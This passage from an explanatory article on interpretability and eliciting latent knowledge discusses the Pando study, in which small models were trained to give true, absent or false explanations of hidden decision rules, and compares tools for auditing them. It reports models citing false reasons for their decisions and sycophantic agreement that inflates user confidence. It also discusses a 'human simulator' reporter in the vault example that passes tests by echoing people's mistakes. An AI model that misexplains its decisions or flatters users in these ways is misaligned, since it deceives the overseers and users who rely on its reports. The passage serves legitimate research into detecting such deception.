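The comparison doesn't show exactly why the mixed training worked, because that training also used about twice as many examples. The probe may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, which is easier than finding something the model inferred. Jayabahu could label the rival cases because he knew the secret bit, but in the vault nobody has labels for the cases where the two reporters disagree.

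Newer methods use a network to translate. Some researchers train a separate decoder to interpret activations, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model. If people can supply training answers only for cases they understand, these translators could also learn to output what people would conclude.

### Does looking inside beat asking?

Asking a model to explain itself is much easier than reading its activations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools that examine a model's internals add to the model's own explanation. They trained 720 versions of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden decision trees. Every case had ten named fields, and each tree used one to four of them.

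A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give no reason, and the rest to cite a false rule based on other fields. For example, a model whose decisions depend on whether logging is switched off might attribute a "yes" answer to tool access being enabled.

A language model then received ten cases with their decisions. In some versions, it also received the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second language model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 new cases.

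Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can improve the best possible accuracy:

gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new case, Y is the model's decision on it, V is the model's explanation, D is the set of ten examples, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has X, D and V, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the gain from the tool can't exceed 10 percentage points. If a true explanation already determines every decision, I is zero and no tool can help.

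The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Information in addition to the ten cases | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's answer when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
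| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were true, asking it worked best. When they were missing or false, the best methods were gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching, a related method that scores each field's contribution. The other tools didn't reliably help, including the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into scores for words, and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another.

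The reason seems to be that a model can represent information without using it. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Which field it was accounted for 47% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not that information affected the decision.

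Even relevance patching had limited success. When the tree used four fields, every method predicted only 57 to 61% of decisions correctly. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That is plausible, but the test may have been unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the researchers used an existing collection made for Gemma, which may have had no features for rules the models learned later.

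### Can people predict the model, and do they know when they can't?

The readers in Pando were language models, so the results don't show which tools would help people. Researchers could run the same test with people by giving one group an explanation and another only the examples, then asking both to predict the model's decisions on new cases. They could give a third group a false explanation to test whether people can tell a good explanation from one that is merely convincing.

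Pando gives some reason to worry about that third group. The readers that asked for reasons and received false ones named the misleading fields 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. Their accuracy was also about two points lower than with no explanation, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

The experiments on apartment prices showed that predicting a model is different from noticing its mistakes, so researchers should test both, and also measure confidence. Suppose people predict 70 of 100 decisions correctly with or without an explanation, but the explanation raises their average confidence from 70% to 90%. They would then expect to make 10 mistakes but actually make 30. Counting correct predictions would miss this harm, and people asked about the explanation would say it helped. Sycophantic answers could also make people overconfident, because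 a user who gives a wrong answer may take the model's agreement as independent support when the model may only be repeating what the user said.

Prediction tests have a further weakness in cases like the vault. Suppose a person believes that the reporter says whether the diamond is really there. If they see a video of a perfect fake, they will think the diamond is safe and predict that the reporter will answer "yes". This prediction counts as correct if the reporter is the human simulator, which answers "yes", and as a mistake if it is the direct translator, which answers "no". The test therefore favours the wrong translator whenever its answers repeat the person's mistakes. Researchers can correct for this by staging cases in which they know about the fake and the person doesn't, but they can only stage tricks that someone has already thought of.
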